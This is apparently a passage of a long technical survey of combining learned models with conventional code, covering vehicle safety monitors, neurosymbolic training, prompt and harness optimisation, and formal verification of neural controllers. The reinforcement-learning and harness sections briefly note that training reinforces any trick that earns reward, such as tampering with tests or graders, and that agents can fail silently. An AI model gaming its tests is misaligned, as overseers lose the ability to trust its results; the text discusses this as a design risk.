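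Here w is the speed of the car ahead and c is the hardest it can brake. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and both can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap falls from 27.8 m to 2.8 m. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the gap must be 7.8 m. Response time matters even more, since increasing it from 0.1 seconds to one second, with equal brakes, raises the required gap to 29.6 m.

The rule can constrain any planner, learned or conventional, much as a safety filter does. It is meant only to keep the car from causing a crash, so other drivers can still hit it. Mobileye also describes using two separate perception systems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar, so that an error in one need not affect the other.

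Waymo described a third arrangement in December 2025, which uses one driver where Nvidia's uses two. A large learned model underlies the driver's perception, prediction and planning, and a separate validation layer in the car checks the driver's trajectories. The public description is too general for outsiders to reproduce the check.

These accounts all come from the companies themselves. Anyone can verify the mathematics of Mobileye's rule, but the mathematics doesn't show whether its cars measure distances well enough to apply it. Crash statistics, even from independent researchers, measure the learned driver and its safeguards together. To judge the safeguards separately, outsiders would need records of when each one intervened, what it detected, and what the car would otherwise have done.

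### Margins, perception and the lack of a safe action

Safety margins that prevent missed dangers also cause more needless interventions. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would require 53.5 m in front of the parked lorry even on dry days. The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where a false alarm interrupts a mission and destroys trust, with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening unnecessarily.

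Margins also work only for errors of a known size. The 2 m allowance in the braking example covers a lorry that is slightly closer than the sensor reports, but not one that the perception system fails to report at all. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the car's description of the scene. Reasoning based on that description may then be formally correct but wrong about the actual scene. In many vehicles, the description comes from another neural network, so the monitor depends on the kind of component it is supposed to guard against.

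A monitor with its own, simpler sensor reduces this dependence if the two sensors fail in different circumstances. Zheng and colleagues also want perception components to report "unknown" when their uncertainty is high, along with the conditions under which their outputs are reliable. The monitor could then restrict the learned controller as uncertainty grows. Engineers would have to set some of those limits from tests, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a threshold calibrated this way is not a formal guarantee.

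In some situations, no fallback action is safe. A car can usually stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. But stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, and an aircraft that is low on fuel cannot circle for long. Two dangers can also require conflicting responses. A pilot might need to climb to avoid the ground and descend to avoid another aircraft. One system that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles the most urgent danger first, even if this takes the aircraft across a boundary it was not supposed to cross. An integrated system can look for one manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs far more to develop.

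In systems that don't control physical equipment, the fallback is often to wait for a person. This works for a disputed refund, where a delay of a few hours does little harm. For a caller who needs emergency medical advice, waiting can be as dangerous as a wrong answer. No equation predicts the caller's condition after each possible reply, either, so a monitor could not calculate a recoverable set.

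## Training a model together with the code around it

Engineers usually train a model first and write the code around it afterwards. To do that, they need examples of what the model itself should output, but sometimes they have only the right answer for the whole system. Suppose a shop has scans of refund slips, each with two handwritten digits, but its accounts record only the sum of each pair. A network should read the digits and code should add them. Without labels for the individual digits, the network has to learn to read them from the sums.

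### Why ordinary code blocks the gradient

For each weight in a network, the training software calculates how much the final error would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. This rate of change is called a slope, and the gradient is the full list of slopes. The software finds them by backpropagation, which starts at the error and works back through every operation that led to it. If one of those operations has no useful slope, the weights before it get no training signal through it.

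Ordinary code contains many such operations. Suppose the network gives each of the ten digits a probability and the code picks the most probable one, a 7. After a tiny change to a weight, the code still picks 7, so the total stays the same and the slope is zero. At the exact point where another digit overtakes the 7, the total jumps and has no slope. An `if` statement that compares a refund with a limit has the same problem, as does a lookup in a price table.

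### Adding up every way to get the answer

One solution is to keep all the network's probabilities instead of picking a digit. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a logic programming language so that a network can supply the probability of a fact. Their program for adding two digits has a single rule:

```
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,X2), digit(Y,Y2), Z is X2+Y2.
```

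The rule means that images X and Y have the total Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is X2 + Y2. The network supplies the probabilities for `digit`.

Take a slip that shows 1 and 2, with a recorded total of 3. Partway through training, the network might output these probabilities:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 9 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image, p | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
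| Second image, q | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so the probability of that total is:

P(3) = p₀q₃ + p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₃q₀ = 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.26

This formula contains only multiplication and addition, so it has a slope everywhere. If p₁ rises slightly, P(3) rises by q₂ = 0.5 times that amount. The slope is 0.2 for p₂, 0.1 for p₀ and p₃, and zero for p₄ through p₉.

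The network computes a raw score for each digit and converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one probability lowers the others. The slope of P(3) with respect to the score of digit i is pᵢ × (slope for pᵢ − P(3)). This is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.096 for digit 1 and negative for every other digit. A training step therefore raises the score for 1 and lowers the rest, although the label was only a 3. Ordinary backpropagation carries the slopes from the scores to the network's weights.

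For longer programs, DeepProbLog turns each question into a diagram of "and" and "or" nodes. It multiplies probabilities at the "and" nodes, adds them at the "or" nodes, and calculates the gradients at the same time.

In tests on adding two handwritten digits, DeepProbLog learned faster and more accurately than a network that had to predict the sum directly. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) explains that the plain network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to learn ten digits. The paper describes the difference with 30,000 training examples as significant but not immense. The larger benefit is that the network can be reused. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program and only a modest loss of accuracy.

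### The cost of exact sums

The number of combinations grows tenfold with each extra digit. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a language of the same name that saves time by keeping only the k most probable ways of reaching an answer. With k = 1, the language would reduce the sum above to p₁q₂. A still faster setting uses the smaller probability for "and" and the larger for "or". For the slip, this gives 0.4 instead of 0.26, and only p₁ has a slope. The table shows the average training time, in seconds, for one pass through the data.

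| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop, k = 10 | Scallop, k = 3 | Scallop, smaller/larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 21,430 | 185 | 72 | 34 |
| Sum of three digits | 30,898 | 1,430 | 71 | 34 |
| Sum of four digits | Did not finish | 4,329 | 77 | 34 |

Scallop's shortcuts did not reduce test accuracy on these sums. They could still mislead a network early in training, when its probabilities are close to random and the few combinations Scallop keeps may not include the correct one.

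Some programs have a structure that makes exact calculation fast. *DeepProofLog* (2025) adds long numbers column by column and passes only the probabilities of the carry to the next column. Two 15-digit numbers have 10³⁰ possible readings, but each column has at most 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so 15 columns require checking only about 3,000 combinations. Someone has to find such a structure for each new problem.

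A Scallop program also learned to play a simple maze game from images. It won 99.4 per cent of test games after 50 practice games, while a plain network won 84.9 per cent after 50,000. But the programmers had given the Scallop program the rules of the maze, which the plain network had to learn. The approach suits tasks like this one, where a few logic rules cover everything the code must do. A program that calls a payment service or searches a large database would be hard to express this way.

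### Sampling and rewarding

Another solution treats the code as a closed box. The network samples its digits at random according to its probabilities, the code runs as usual, and the software rewards the network if the result is right. Let c be the sampled choice, p(c) its probability and R(c) the reward. The average reward is the sum of p(c) × R(c) over all choices. Since the slope of log p(c) is the slope of p(c) divided by p(c), it follows that:

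slope of the average reward = average of [R(c) × slope of log p(c)]

This is the score-function formula, the basis of many reinforcement learning methods. It does not include the derivative of the code, so the code can contain any branches, lookups or calls to outside services. The software estimates the average on the right-hand side by running the program repeatedly.

The drawback is high variance, meaning that the estimates scatter widely. Suppose the reward for the refund slip is 1 if the total is 3 and 0 otherwise. For the score of digit 1 in the first image, a run contributes 0.6 if it samples 1 and the total is right (20 per cent of runs), −0.4 if it samples another digit and the total is right (6 per cent), and 0 if the total is wrong (74 per cent). The average is 0.096, exactly the slope that DeepProbLog calculates, but reducing the typical error to a tenth of that value takes about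 800 runs. A common remedy is to subtract the average reward, 0.26, from every reward. This leaves the slope unchanged and reduces the number of runs to about 500.

Longer tasks are much harder, because a random guess almost never earns a reward. A handwritten formula with four digits and three arithmetic signs has 10⁴ × 4³ = 640,000 possible readings. On a test with formulas of up to seven symbols, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 3.4 per cent for a reinforcement learning method and 97.85 per cent for Scallop. A method designed for this task, which works backwards from the right answer to correct the symbols, reached 98.5 per cent.

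That method belongs to a family called abductive learning, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe in their review, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. If the network reads 1 and 5 on a slip with a total of 3, the software looks for the closest reading that gives 3, such as 1 and 2, and trains the network on that. No gradient has to pass through the code. But the corrected reading may be wrong too, and Marconato and colleagues warn that such methods are more likely to settle on a poor solution.

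### Smooth approximations

Engineers can also replace the code with a formula that behaves similarly but has a slope. Suppose a program sends refunds above €100 to a manager. A smooth version sends a share of each refund to the manager:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(amount − 100) / w))

With w = 5, the formula gives a share of 0.12 for a €90 refund and 0.88 for a €110 refund. With w = 1, it is closer to the real rule, but its slope at €90 is more than 400 times smaller, so training gets almost no gradient from that refund. Setting w = 5 avoids this, but it trains the network for a program that handles 12 per cent of a €90 refund one way and 88 per cent another, while the real program handles each refund entirely one way.

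Logic rules also have smooth versions. Logic Tensor Networks give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and normally compute "and" by multiplying the degrees. If statement A has degree 0.5, "A and A" has degree 0.25, although it means the same as A. Marconato and colleagues point out that logically equivalent rules can therefore train a network differently, and that the highest score may not correspond to any true solution of the original rules.

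An approximation can also work well on short problems and fail on longer ones. Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a differentiable version of the programming language Forth on sorting, where a network had to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two or three numbers, both systems sorted every test list. After training on lists of four, DeepProbLog sorted every list of eight or 64, while the Forth system, according to its developers' figures, sorted 49 per cent of the lists of eight and 21 per cent of the lists of 64.

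A network can serve as the approximation. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that use a network in place of a part of a program that hasn't been written yet, and then use that network to guide the search for suitable code. Other methods train a network first and then search for a program that behaves like it.

### Right totals from wrong digits

A network can get every total right without having learned to read the digits. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, one of two training slips shows 4 and 5 with a total of 9, and the other shows 3 and 2 with a total of 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both totals right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark with only four kinds of sum,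 in which three ways of reading the digits satisfy all four sums but only one is correct.

More data helps if it rules out the wrong readings. A slip with two 1s and a total of 2 fixes the meaning of 1, provided that the network reads identical digits in the same way. But some rules leave an ambiguity that no amount of data can resolve. For example, if a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that confuses the two still makes the right decision every time. If the same network is then used with a rule that lets ambulances cross red lights in an emergency, it may drive at pedestrians because it mistakes them for red lights.

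All three solutions have this problem because the ambiguity is in the task, not in the method of calculating slopes. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, labels for the final answer are not enough to identify the correct intermediate symbols.

A second task that uses the same symbols can rule out false readings. Reading 4 and 5 as 3 and 6 gives the right sum, but the product is 18 instead of 20. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), three kinds of system all learned the wrong digits when trained on addition alone, but the right ones when trained on addition and multiplication together. Labelling some of the digits by hand also helps, if the shop can afford it. A shortcut does no harm where only the total matters, but it becomes dangerous when someone reuses the digit reader elsewhere or treats its readings as an explanation.

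### Optimising prompts while the weights stay fixed

Developers who use a commercial language model through a provider's service usually cannot change its weights, but they can change its prompt. Text has no slope, so software has to search for better wording by trying it. DSPy, which Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates this search. The developer declares the inputs and outputs of each model call, writes ordinary code to connect the calls, and supplies test cases with a scoring function. For the refund program, an optimiser might then proceed as follows:

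1. Run the program on 50 past cases whose correct decisions are known.
2. Collect the model's inputs and replies from the runs that ended correctly, for use as examples in the prompt.
3. Have a model propose several versions of the instructions.
4. Score different combinations of instructions and examples, and keep the best.

The score measures the final decision, so the optimiser can improve an early call without anyone specifying what that call should return. The winning prompt may suit those 50 cases better than new ones, so the shop needs to test it on other cases.

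A later optimiser, GEPA (2025), also uses what happened during the runs. A language model reads the record, including error messages, and rewrites the prompt to address the problem. GEPA keeps a varied set of prompts, including some that are best on only a few cases, so that a useful idea can survive in a prompt with a low average score. The paper's title claims that this approach "can outperform reinforcement learning". This is plausible when only a few runs are practical, because an error message can identify the mistake, which a reward of 0 does not.

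### Evolving a whole harness

The same idea extends from the prompt to the rest of the harness. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with a harness that had only a command line as a tool and let an agent improve it over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. GPT-5.4 did all the work, and its weights never changed. In each round, the system:

1. ran every one of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice;
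2. compared the results with the previous round's predictions and undid edits that had not worked;
3. had one agent read the traces and write a report on why each task succeeded or failed;
4. had another agent edit the harness files and predict which tasks each edit would fix or break.

The editing agent could not cheat by changing the tests, the model or the amount of reasoning allowed.

The success rate rose from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. With the same model, OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9 per cent. Two automatic methods that started from the same simple harness but changed only the prompt text scored 68.9 and 72.3 per cent. (Barbaste and colleagues mistakenly give 71.9 per cent as the evolved harness's score on SWE-bench Verified.)

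However, Lin and colleagues developed and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks, and they reported the best of ten rounds from a single experiment. The gain amounts to six or seven tasks, and choosing the best round favours lucky ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which they did not use in development, the evolved harness resolved 75.6 per cent of the 500 issues and the original 75.2 per cent, a difference of two issues. The evolved harness also used 12 per cent fewer tokens. So there is good evidence that the harness improved on the benchmark used to develop it, but little evidence that it made the model more capable at other coding work.

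The harness also helped other models on Terminal-Bench 2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 percentage points, Qwen-3.6-Plus 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.1. The changes are therefore not specific to GPT-5.4, but they could still be specific to the benchmark's 89 tasks.

To find out which changes mattered, the team added each part of the evolved harness to the original separately.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
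|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With new memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| Complete evolved harness | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The middleware is code that forces one last check before the agent finishes. The gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3, and on hard tasks it did worse than memory alone. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts pushed the model to check its work, so it spent its limited time on repeated checks. They also conclude that strategy written in prose does not transfer well. That conclusion is too broad, because the memory, the most useful part, consists of 12 written lessons. The memory may help more than the system prompt because it covers particular pitfalls, while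 the system prompt gives 79 lines of general advice.

The agent was much better at predicting improvements than regressions. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7 per cent improved, about five times the rate for random guesses. It predicted only 11.1 per cent of the tasks that got worse, about twice the random rate. Anyone who uses such a system therefore has to rerun the old tests after every edit.

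### Reinforcement learning inside a harness

A developer who controls the weights can train a language model inside the harness. The model works on a task, such as repairing a bug, and the harness carries out its tool calls as usual. When the run ends, tests determine the reward. The score-function formula then makes the model's own tokens more likely if the run did better than average and less likely if it did worse. This method doesn't require a slope for the harness, so the harness code can stay as it is. Barbaste and colleagues mention an early example, Lingma SWE-GPT, whose developers trained a model together with the steps of a software repair process.

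High variance is a serious problem in this kind of training. A run may contain 50 tool calls and thousands of tokens but receive only one reward, so the basic method gives a useless search the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Developers often run the same task several times and compare each reward with the group's average, which at least distinguishes a good run from an ordinary run on an easy task. They also have to protect the tests and the grader from tampering, because training will reinforce any trick that gets a reward.

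The trained model may come to depend on details of the harness it was trained with. If the harness always runs the tests after an edit, the model gets no extra reward for running them itself and may never learn to. It could then submit untested code when used in a harness that doesn't run tests automatically. It may also come to rely on a particular editing format, set of tool names, or length at which output is cut off. The network trained on a safety filter's corrections, described earlier, had a similar weakness, because it never learned to avoid the mistakes that the filter repaired.

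Lin and colleagues' results show a related dependence in the other direction, with a harness fitted to a model. They developed the harness with GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, where the model gained 7.3 points. It gained only 2.3 points at the settings just below and just above. They attribute the smaller gains to step and time limits that suited the high setting.

It is harder to show that training caused a model to depend on a harness. A model that scores several points lower in an unfamiliar harness may lack practice with it, or the harness may be worse. A clean test would train two copies of one model in different harnesses and then run each copy in both. Developers can reduce the risk of dependence by varying tool names, formats and limits during training, so that no single habit always works. This probably takes more training runs, and a company that sells its model together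 with its own harness has less reason to pay for them.

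## Proving properties of the whole system

A proof can cover every situation that a model of the system allows, whereas tests cover only the situations somebody tries. But a proof about a whole system has to combine facts about the network, the code around it and the data that passes between them, and no single tool handles all of these well. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) divides the proof into steps that suit different tools and presents a language, also called Vehicle, that connects the tools.

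They write the complete system as s(u∘f∘e), where s is the conventional program and f is the network. The encoder e turns the program's data into the scaled numbers that the network takes as input, and the decoder u turns the network's output back into something the program can use. The circles mean that e runs first, then f, then u. The aim is to prove that the system has some property Ψ, such as "the car never leaves the road". The proof has three steps:

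1. Show that the network f has a property Ξ, stated in scaled numbers.
2. Show that any network with property Ξ, placed between the encoder and the decoder, has a property Φ, stated in the program's own units.
3. Show that the program s has property Ψ whenever the component it calls has property Φ.

Step 1 needs an automatic solver, because a network's individual weights have no meaning that a person could reason about. Step 3 suits a proof assistant, which is software that checks every line of a proof a person writes. The proof in step 3 doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds for any component with property Φ. Step 2 connects steps 1 and 3, and neither kind of tool is good at it.

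### From a requirement to a checked proof

Daggitt and colleagues use the example of a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. At each time step, the car's position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per step and the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

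A small network steers. It receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c. The proof needs the network to have this property, which is Φ:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25

If the car moved as far in the next step as it did between the two readings, it would end up at 2x − y. To cancel that movement, the network should output a value close to −(2x − y), and Φ requires the error to be less than 1.25 metres.

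For step 3, the equations of motion show that the car's next distance from the centre is less than the sum of four errors:

- the network's miss, up to 1.25 m
- the change in the wind, up to 1 m
- the error in the current reading, which counts twice, up to 0.5 m
- the error in the previous reading, up to 0.25 m

The total is 3 metres, half the width of the road. So if the car was on the road at the last two steps, both readings were within 3.25 metres, which means Φ applies and the car is still on the road at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so a car that starts safely, for example at rest in the centre with no wind, stays on the road for a drive of any length. Daggitt and colleagues wrote out this argument in the proof assistant Agda, which checked it.

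Step 2 deals with the scaling. The encoder computes (x + 4) / 8, which converts positions from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the scaled current and previous readings, the condition on the output becomes:

2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

Vehicle does this conversion automatically. For step 1, it uses a solver called Marabou to search for any pair of inputs within the limits that makes the middle expression 2.75 or less, and then for any pair that makes it 5.25 or more. If Marabou shows that no such pair exists in either case, the network has the property for every possible pair of readings, including pairs that never occurred in training. Vehicle can also turn Φ into a smooth penalty for use in training, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pass.

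Finally, Vehicle exports Φ to Agda as a fact about the network, and Agda combines it with the argument about the car. Agda calls Vehicle to confirm that Marabou's result is on record and that the network file is still the one Marabou verified. Agda does not examine the network itself.

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues repeated the car proof in three more proof assistants (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). They also used Rocq to prove that a simulated device for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin stays safe over unlimited time. A network uses five facts about the patient to choose each dose, and the drug concentration changes continuously between doses. That proof is about 1,200 lines long. Each result is only as reliable as the Vehicle compiler and the solver. Isabelle/HOL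 and Imandra also have no link to Vehicle's stored results, so a person must check that the network in use is the verified one.

### The embedding gap

The scaled inequality expresses the same requirement as Φ, but a road engineer would not recognise 0.09375 as a position near the edge of the road. Engineers state requirements about distances and speeds, while verifiers work on scaled vectors. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about physical quantities with proofs about scaled vectors.

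Someone could do the conversion by hand for a car with two inputs, but a network that reads images may have tens of thousands, and writing out its scaled property in a proof assistant would be impractical. Automatic solvers can't do the conversion either, because an encoder may contain arbitrary code. Developers usually write the requirement three times, for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree.

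Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give an example of how a translation can go wrong. Suppose the encoder represents a program's yes-or-no field as 0 or 1. A solver could treat the two values as separate cases, but every additional case makes verification much slower, so engineers usually let the field take any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range covers both 0 and 1. But the solver may report a violation at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no, and the engineers then don't learn whether the actual program can violate the property.

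Mistakes are harder to spot in long specifications. The common requirement that small changes to an image should not change its label takes one line of mathematics, but Cordeiro and colleagues' example in VNN-LIB, the standard format for solvers, is a couple of thousand lines long.

The network in the car can also behave differently from the network in the proof, because most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who looked for inputs where rounding matters and found violations of properties that a verifier had certified. The rounded result also depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and the standard file format for networks does not specify that order.

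### What network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare solvers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven ranked solvers and 25 sets of tasks. A solver earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won. The table shows the range of network sizes, where parameters are the numbers adjusted during training.

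| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft taxiing from generated images | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

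These figures are the sizes of the networks in the tasks, and a tool that ran out of time on a task scored nothing. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. For VGGNet16, the easiest properties to verify allow a single pixel to change, and the hardest allow every pixel to change slightly. Transformers, the design behind language models, are hard to verify even when small. The networks in the transformer benchmark were cut to two or three layers, and they classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

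The taxiing task shows one way to state a property of a network that takes camera images as input. Nobody can describe every possible image of a taxiway, so the researchers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The solver then works with those four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, which may not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

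### When an output changes the next input

Most of these tasks involve a single pass through a network. In a vehicle, the network's output moves the vehicle, which changes the network's next input. Closed-loop verification covers this whole cycle. A common method takes the set of all possible starting states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets includes a crash, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

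The exact set of states that the system can reach is usually too complicated to calculate, so tools calculate a simpler set that contains it. This over-approximation keeps the proof valid, but the error grows with each step. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and a network moves it by −0.5x at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step. A tool that records only ranges stores −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for the movement, but not the fact that the two always have opposite signs. It therefore adds the ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the car is within a millimetre of the centre, but the calculated range extends 58 metres to either side.

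Real tools keep track of some of these relationships, so their sets grow more slowly. But each step still starts from a set that is already too large, and eventually the set includes a crash that could never happen. Dividing the starting states into small pieces and checking each piece separately reduces the error but requires many more calculations.

The cross-wind proof avoids this growth because it covers only one step, from any pair of safe positions to another safe position. Tools that follow the sets forward usually give guarantees only for a limited time, as Daggitt and colleagues (2026) point out. The hard part of a one-step proof is finding a suitable set of states that the system never leaves, which is much like finding the recoverable set for a fallback controller.

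### Proving one stretch of track at a time

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania combined the two methods in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021). They studied a simulated F1/10, a small autonomous racing car that steers by lidar, on tracks 1.5 metres wide. They built the tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of either 90 or 120 degrees.

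For each kind of segment, the team defined an entry region and an exit region, which limit the car's position, heading and speed. They then proved two facts:

- From anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- A car in the exit region of any segment is also in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

Together, these facts show that the car can complete any track made of such segments, in any order. Over-approximation error builds up only within a segment, because the calculation restarts from a known region at the next one. Straights can have any length above a minimum, because the team proved that the car keeps returning to the same small range of positions and headings as it moves forward.

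The driving networks had two layers of 64 neurons each, and smaller networks recognised the type of segment. The proof allowed for mistakes by these smaller networks, because a sharp turn can look like a straight until its corner comes within lidar range. The team divided each turn's entry region into 1,000 pieces of about 5 by 5 millimetres to limit the growth of errors.

| Segment | Pieces | Average hours per piece | Hours spent on the networks |
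|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.80 | 0.31 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.08 | 0.35 |
| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.22 | 0.58 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.41 | 0.53 |
| Straight, start | 20 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Straight, continuing | 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The team ran about 36,500 hours of calculation in total, in parallel on an 80-core machine. Only about 5 per cent of that time went on the networks, so a faster network verifier would have helped very little. The rest went on the car's motion and the lidar, where a beam that might hit either of two walls creates two cases to follow. Modelling the controller's timing realistically added much more calculation. The controller acts only ten times a second, so the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before it reacts. Without allowing for this delay, 20 pieces per turn would have been enough.

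The result is strong for the simulated car, but its lidar was simpler than the real car's. It had 21 beams instead of 1,081, and each beam returned the exact distance to the wall. The entry region was also only about 10 centimetres wide and covered a single speed. Ivanov and colleagues had to retrain the networks three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded. Dividing up the task did help in practice, since none of the single networks they trained for a whole track completed a lap.

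### Letting a model propose and a checker accept

No solver can prove such properties for a large language model, because the networks are too big and nobody can write a property Φ for "answers the customer well". The alternative is to have the model propose an answer together with evidence that it is right, and have a small trusted program check the evidence before the system does anything else. This requires no proof about the model itself.

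Researchers already use this method for the verifiers themselves. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, explains that solvers like Marabou are large programs with bugs and rounding errors of their own, and that proving them correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, the solver can output a certificate for each result. For Marabou, the certificate relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about sets of linear inequalities that have no solution. Take these three:

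2x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 1, y ≥ 3

Adding twice the second inequality to the third gives 2x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts the first. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate. Finding suitable multipliers for thousands of inequalities is hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. A network needs a tree of such certificates because the solver splits the problem into cases by which neurons are active.

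The first checker for these certificates was written in C++ and also had rounding errors. A later team wrote one in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, and proved it correct. Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic makes it slower.

Komendantskaya's larger goal is a program that comes with checked proofs for the network, the conversion and the surrounding code. She calls this proof-carrying neurosymbolic code, after a 1990s idea in which a program carries a proof of its own safety. Vehicle provides part of this, but users still have to trust the solver's result because Vehicle does not yet pass certificates to the proof assistant.

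Mathematicians can use a language model in the same way. The model writes a proof in the language of a proof assistant, whose core is a small program that checks each step. A proof that passes is valid whether the model understood the problem, guessed or copied. The model can also write a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification. Once the checker accepts the proof, the program is conventional code that meets its specification on every run.

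Anything that passes the proof checker has the stated property, provided that the checker is correct. This guarantee holds however bad the learned component is, as with runtime switching, and it is much stronger than the one a schema check gives. But the model may never produce a proof that passes, so the program around it needs a limit on attempts and a way to handle failure. The checker also has to reject unproved assumptions that nobody has approved, because a single false one can make any statement provable.

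### Whether the property is the right one

A checker can verify that a program has a stated property, but not that the property is what anyone wanted. Suppose a bank has a model write a transfer function, with a proof that the total of all balances never changes. A function that does nothing would pass, and so would one that pays the wrong customer. The bank could also require the payer's balance to fall by the requested amount and the payee's to rise by the same amount. But a request to transfer −€50 would then move €50 from the payee to the payer, and the proof would still be valid.

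Komendantskaya's own example has a similar weakness. A network controls a car that follows another at constant speed, and she requires it to brake at full force whenever the gap is longer than the braking distance. This prevents a collision, but taken literally, it makes the car brake even when the other is a kilometre ahead, so the car could never follow anything. She presents it as a toy example, and its original hand-written controller only braked. A usable property would require braking only when the gap is nearly too short.

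The cross-wind property also allows odd behaviour. If the wind changes and sensor errors alternate in the worst way, the car can swerve almost from one edge of the road to the other at every step without violating Φ. The proof doesn't cover gusts stronger than the assumed limit.

Engineers can look for such gaps by trying to think of a useless or harmful program that would satisfy the property. This is easier if they can read the property, so it helps to state it in metres, as Vehicle does, and let the compiler produce the scaled version. Even so, some of Vehicle's specifications exceed 300 lines. Daggitt and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the safety requirements are the parts that engineers can state and prove, such as staying on the road, and the network can be used to improve everything else. For the cross-wind car, engineers would then address swerving through training and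 testing.

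## Finding which part caused a failure

Few systems are proved correct, and even those can fail if the proof's assumptions are false. Someone then has to find out which part caused the failure. For a conventional program, the first clue is often a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the code detected the error. If a model misread a message nine steps earlier and every function since then has worked correctly, the stack trace won't show the cause.

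Some failures produce no stack trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished but raises no error and answers fluently.

### From step 3 to step 12

Suppose a customer orders two lamps and reports that one arrived broken. The refund program runs as follows:

| Step | Part | What happens |
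|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Loads the message: "The smaller lamp arrived broken." |
| 2 | Code | Loads order 1042: line 1 is a desk lamp at €49.80, line 2 a floor lamp at €89.00 |
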